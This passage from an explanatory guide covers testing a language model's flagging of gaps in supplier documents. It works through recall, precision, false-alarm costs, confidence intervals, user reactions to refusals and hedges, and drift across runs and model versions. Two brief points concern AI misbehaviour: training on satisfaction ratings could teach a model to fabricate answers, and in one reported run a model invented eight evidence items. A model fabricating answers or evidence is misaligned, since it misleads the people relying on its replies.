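Narrow questions work better for a judge than a request for an overall grade. For the encryption case, the tester could ask "Does the reply state that the document names no encryption method for stored data?" and "Does it present any method as the supplier's?" The tester should label about 100 replies by hand before looking at the judge's labels. The sample should include replies to complete documents, because even a small error rate matters there. If a judge mistook 5% of ordinary answers for flagged gaps, a prompt that raised two false alarms in 100 replies would appear to raise about seven.

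### Two prompts on 100 pairs

Suppose the tester tries two prompts on 100 matched pairs, with one question per document. With prompt A, the model flags 60 of the 100 gaps and raises two false alarms on the complete documents. With prompt B, it flags 92 gaps and raises 15 false alarms. For simplicity, assume every answer about a complete document is correct.

| Measure | Calculation | Prompt A | Prompt B |
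|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention recall | Gaps flagged ÷ all gaps | 60% | 92% |
| False-alarm rate | False alarms ÷ complete documents | 2% | 15% |
| Precision | Gaps flagged ÷ all flags | 60 of 62, or 97% | 92 of 107, or 86% |
| Coverage | Questions answered ÷ all questions | 138 of 200, or 69% | 93 of 200, or 46.5% |
| Accuracy on answered items | Correct answers ÷ questions answered | 98 of 138, or 71% | 85 of 93, or 91% |

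No single measure is enough to choose between the prompts. Prompt B has much better recall, but recall doesn't count false alarms, and Moon's results illustrate that frequent abstention alone proves little. Accuracy on answered questions is also higher with B, though a model could score well on this measure by answering only the easiest questions.

Half of the test documents have a gap, which is probably a far higher share than in the company's files. Suppose the company has 1,000 documents and 50 of them have gaps. If recall and false-alarm rates stay the same, the model misses 20 gaps with prompt A and raises 19 false alarms. With prompt B, it misses four gaps but raises about 143 false alarms. Precision falls to 61% for A and 24% for B, so about three in four of B's flags are wrong.

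Which prompt is better depends on how harmful a missed gap is compared with a false alarm. A false alarm might make the employee search for a few minutes, while a missed gap might leave customer records unprotected. The table gives the total harm from both errors as an equivalent number of false alarms.

| Cost of one missed gap | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | 20 × 10 + 19 = 219 | 4 × 10 + 143 = about 183 |
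| 5 false alarms | 20 × 5 + 19 = 119 | 4 × 5 + 143 = about 163 |

Prompt B is better in the first case and prompt A in the second. The two are equally good when one missed gap is as bad as nearly eight false alarms.

These totals are less precise than they look. The 95% interval for 92 successes in 100 is roughly 85% to 96%, which is the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result. The interval for 15 false alarms in 100 is about 9% to 23%. On 950 complete documents, that is about 90 to 220 false alarms, and at the upper end prompt A would be the better choice even if one missed gap were as bad as ten false alarms. Since most of the company's documents are complete, the tester would learn most by adding complete documents to the test.

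Very small tests can be misleading. The simple system in the Korean study refused all ten unanswerable questions, but the 95% confidence interval for its true refusal rate extends down to 72%.

### How people react to admitted uncertainty

The harm a false alarm does also depends on how people react to it. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate an AI system's replies to 18 questions. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the replies were refusals, and the rest were split evenly between correct answers and hallucinations. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then with hallucinations, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the correct answers. If a developer used ratings like these in training, the model could learn to fabricate answers.

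The refusals in that study were much less helpful than a good flag. In some, the system said only "I'm unable to answer that question". In the rest, it added that it had found too little information or conflicting information. When the system refused twice, adding a reason raised average satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused four times, the increase was small and not statistically significant. Overall ratings of the system did not differ significantly between the groups. People also did not consider its other answers more accurate when it sometimes refused.

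Satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a reply helped. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Some had help from a fictional AI system that was right only half the time. When its answers contained no hedges, users got 63.9% of the questions right. When some of its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", users got 72.8% right, mainly because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. But these users were less inclined to use the system again. People who had no AI help did best, at 74.2%, so the hedges made the system less harmful but not useful.

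The exact wording matters too. "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, which was not statistically significant. In Zhou and colleagues' game, people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 68% of the time when it began "I'm fairly sure it's". A mild hedge may therefore do little to stop an employee from copying an unsupported claim.

People also differ in how they react when a system declines to answer. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. For one group, the adviser withheld its advice on randomly chosen decisions. People in that group who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice they did receive, apparently because they had less of it to weigh against their own judgement. Those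 who didn't consider themselves knowledgeable tended to accept less. In interviews for *Learning from AVA* (2026), a study of an AI assistant for policy researchers, one user found "I don't know" very useful, while another would switch to Google if the assistant kept giving that reply.

If a company asked employees which prompt's replies they preferred, it might well choose prompt A, which produces fewer flags and misses more gaps. A better trial would give employees replies from each prompt and count how many ask the supplier about encryption when they need to, and how many ask when the document already contains the answer.

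### Repeat runs and new models

Even recent models change some of their decisions between runs. *Phenomenon-first problem formulation with language models in metal-organic frameworks* (2026), a chemistry study, gave GPT-6 Astra the same 80 inputs twice and allowed it to abstain when an input did not support a distinctive idea. It abstained on 23 inputs the first time and 17 the second. All six changes were from abstaining to proposing an idea.

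Running a prompt many times also reveals rare failures. In an experiment reported in *Depth and Autonomy* (2025), a model could either abstain or list evidence it would have to invent. It listed nothing in 49 of 50 runs and invented eight items in the other. A tester who ran the prompt only once would almost certainly have missed the failure.

Khoeurn and colleagues recommend running the test at least three times, averaging the results for each question, and then averaging across questions. Five runs on 100 pairs show how consistent the model is, but they still cover only 100 pairs, so the tester can't count them as 500 pairs when calculating an interval.

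The whole test needs repeating when the model changes, even if the new model is better overall. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that an update can raise a model's average accuracy and still make it fail cases it used to get right. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that one company's search prompts passed every test with an early version of GPT-4 but failed 2% with GPT-4.1 and 2.7% with GPT-4.5. In AgentAbstain, newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping when they should, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks and worse at stopping.

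A provider can change a model without changing its name. In the chemistry study, "GPT-6 Astra" was an alias that the provider can point to a different version, so the researchers couldn't confirm that both runs had used the same version. If the provider offers dated versions, the tester should choose one and record it with the results.

When the judge is replaced with a newer version, the tester should have it grade the hand-labelled replies before comparing new scores with old ones. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that newer versions of models used to grade search results often got cases wrong that older versions had graded correctly.
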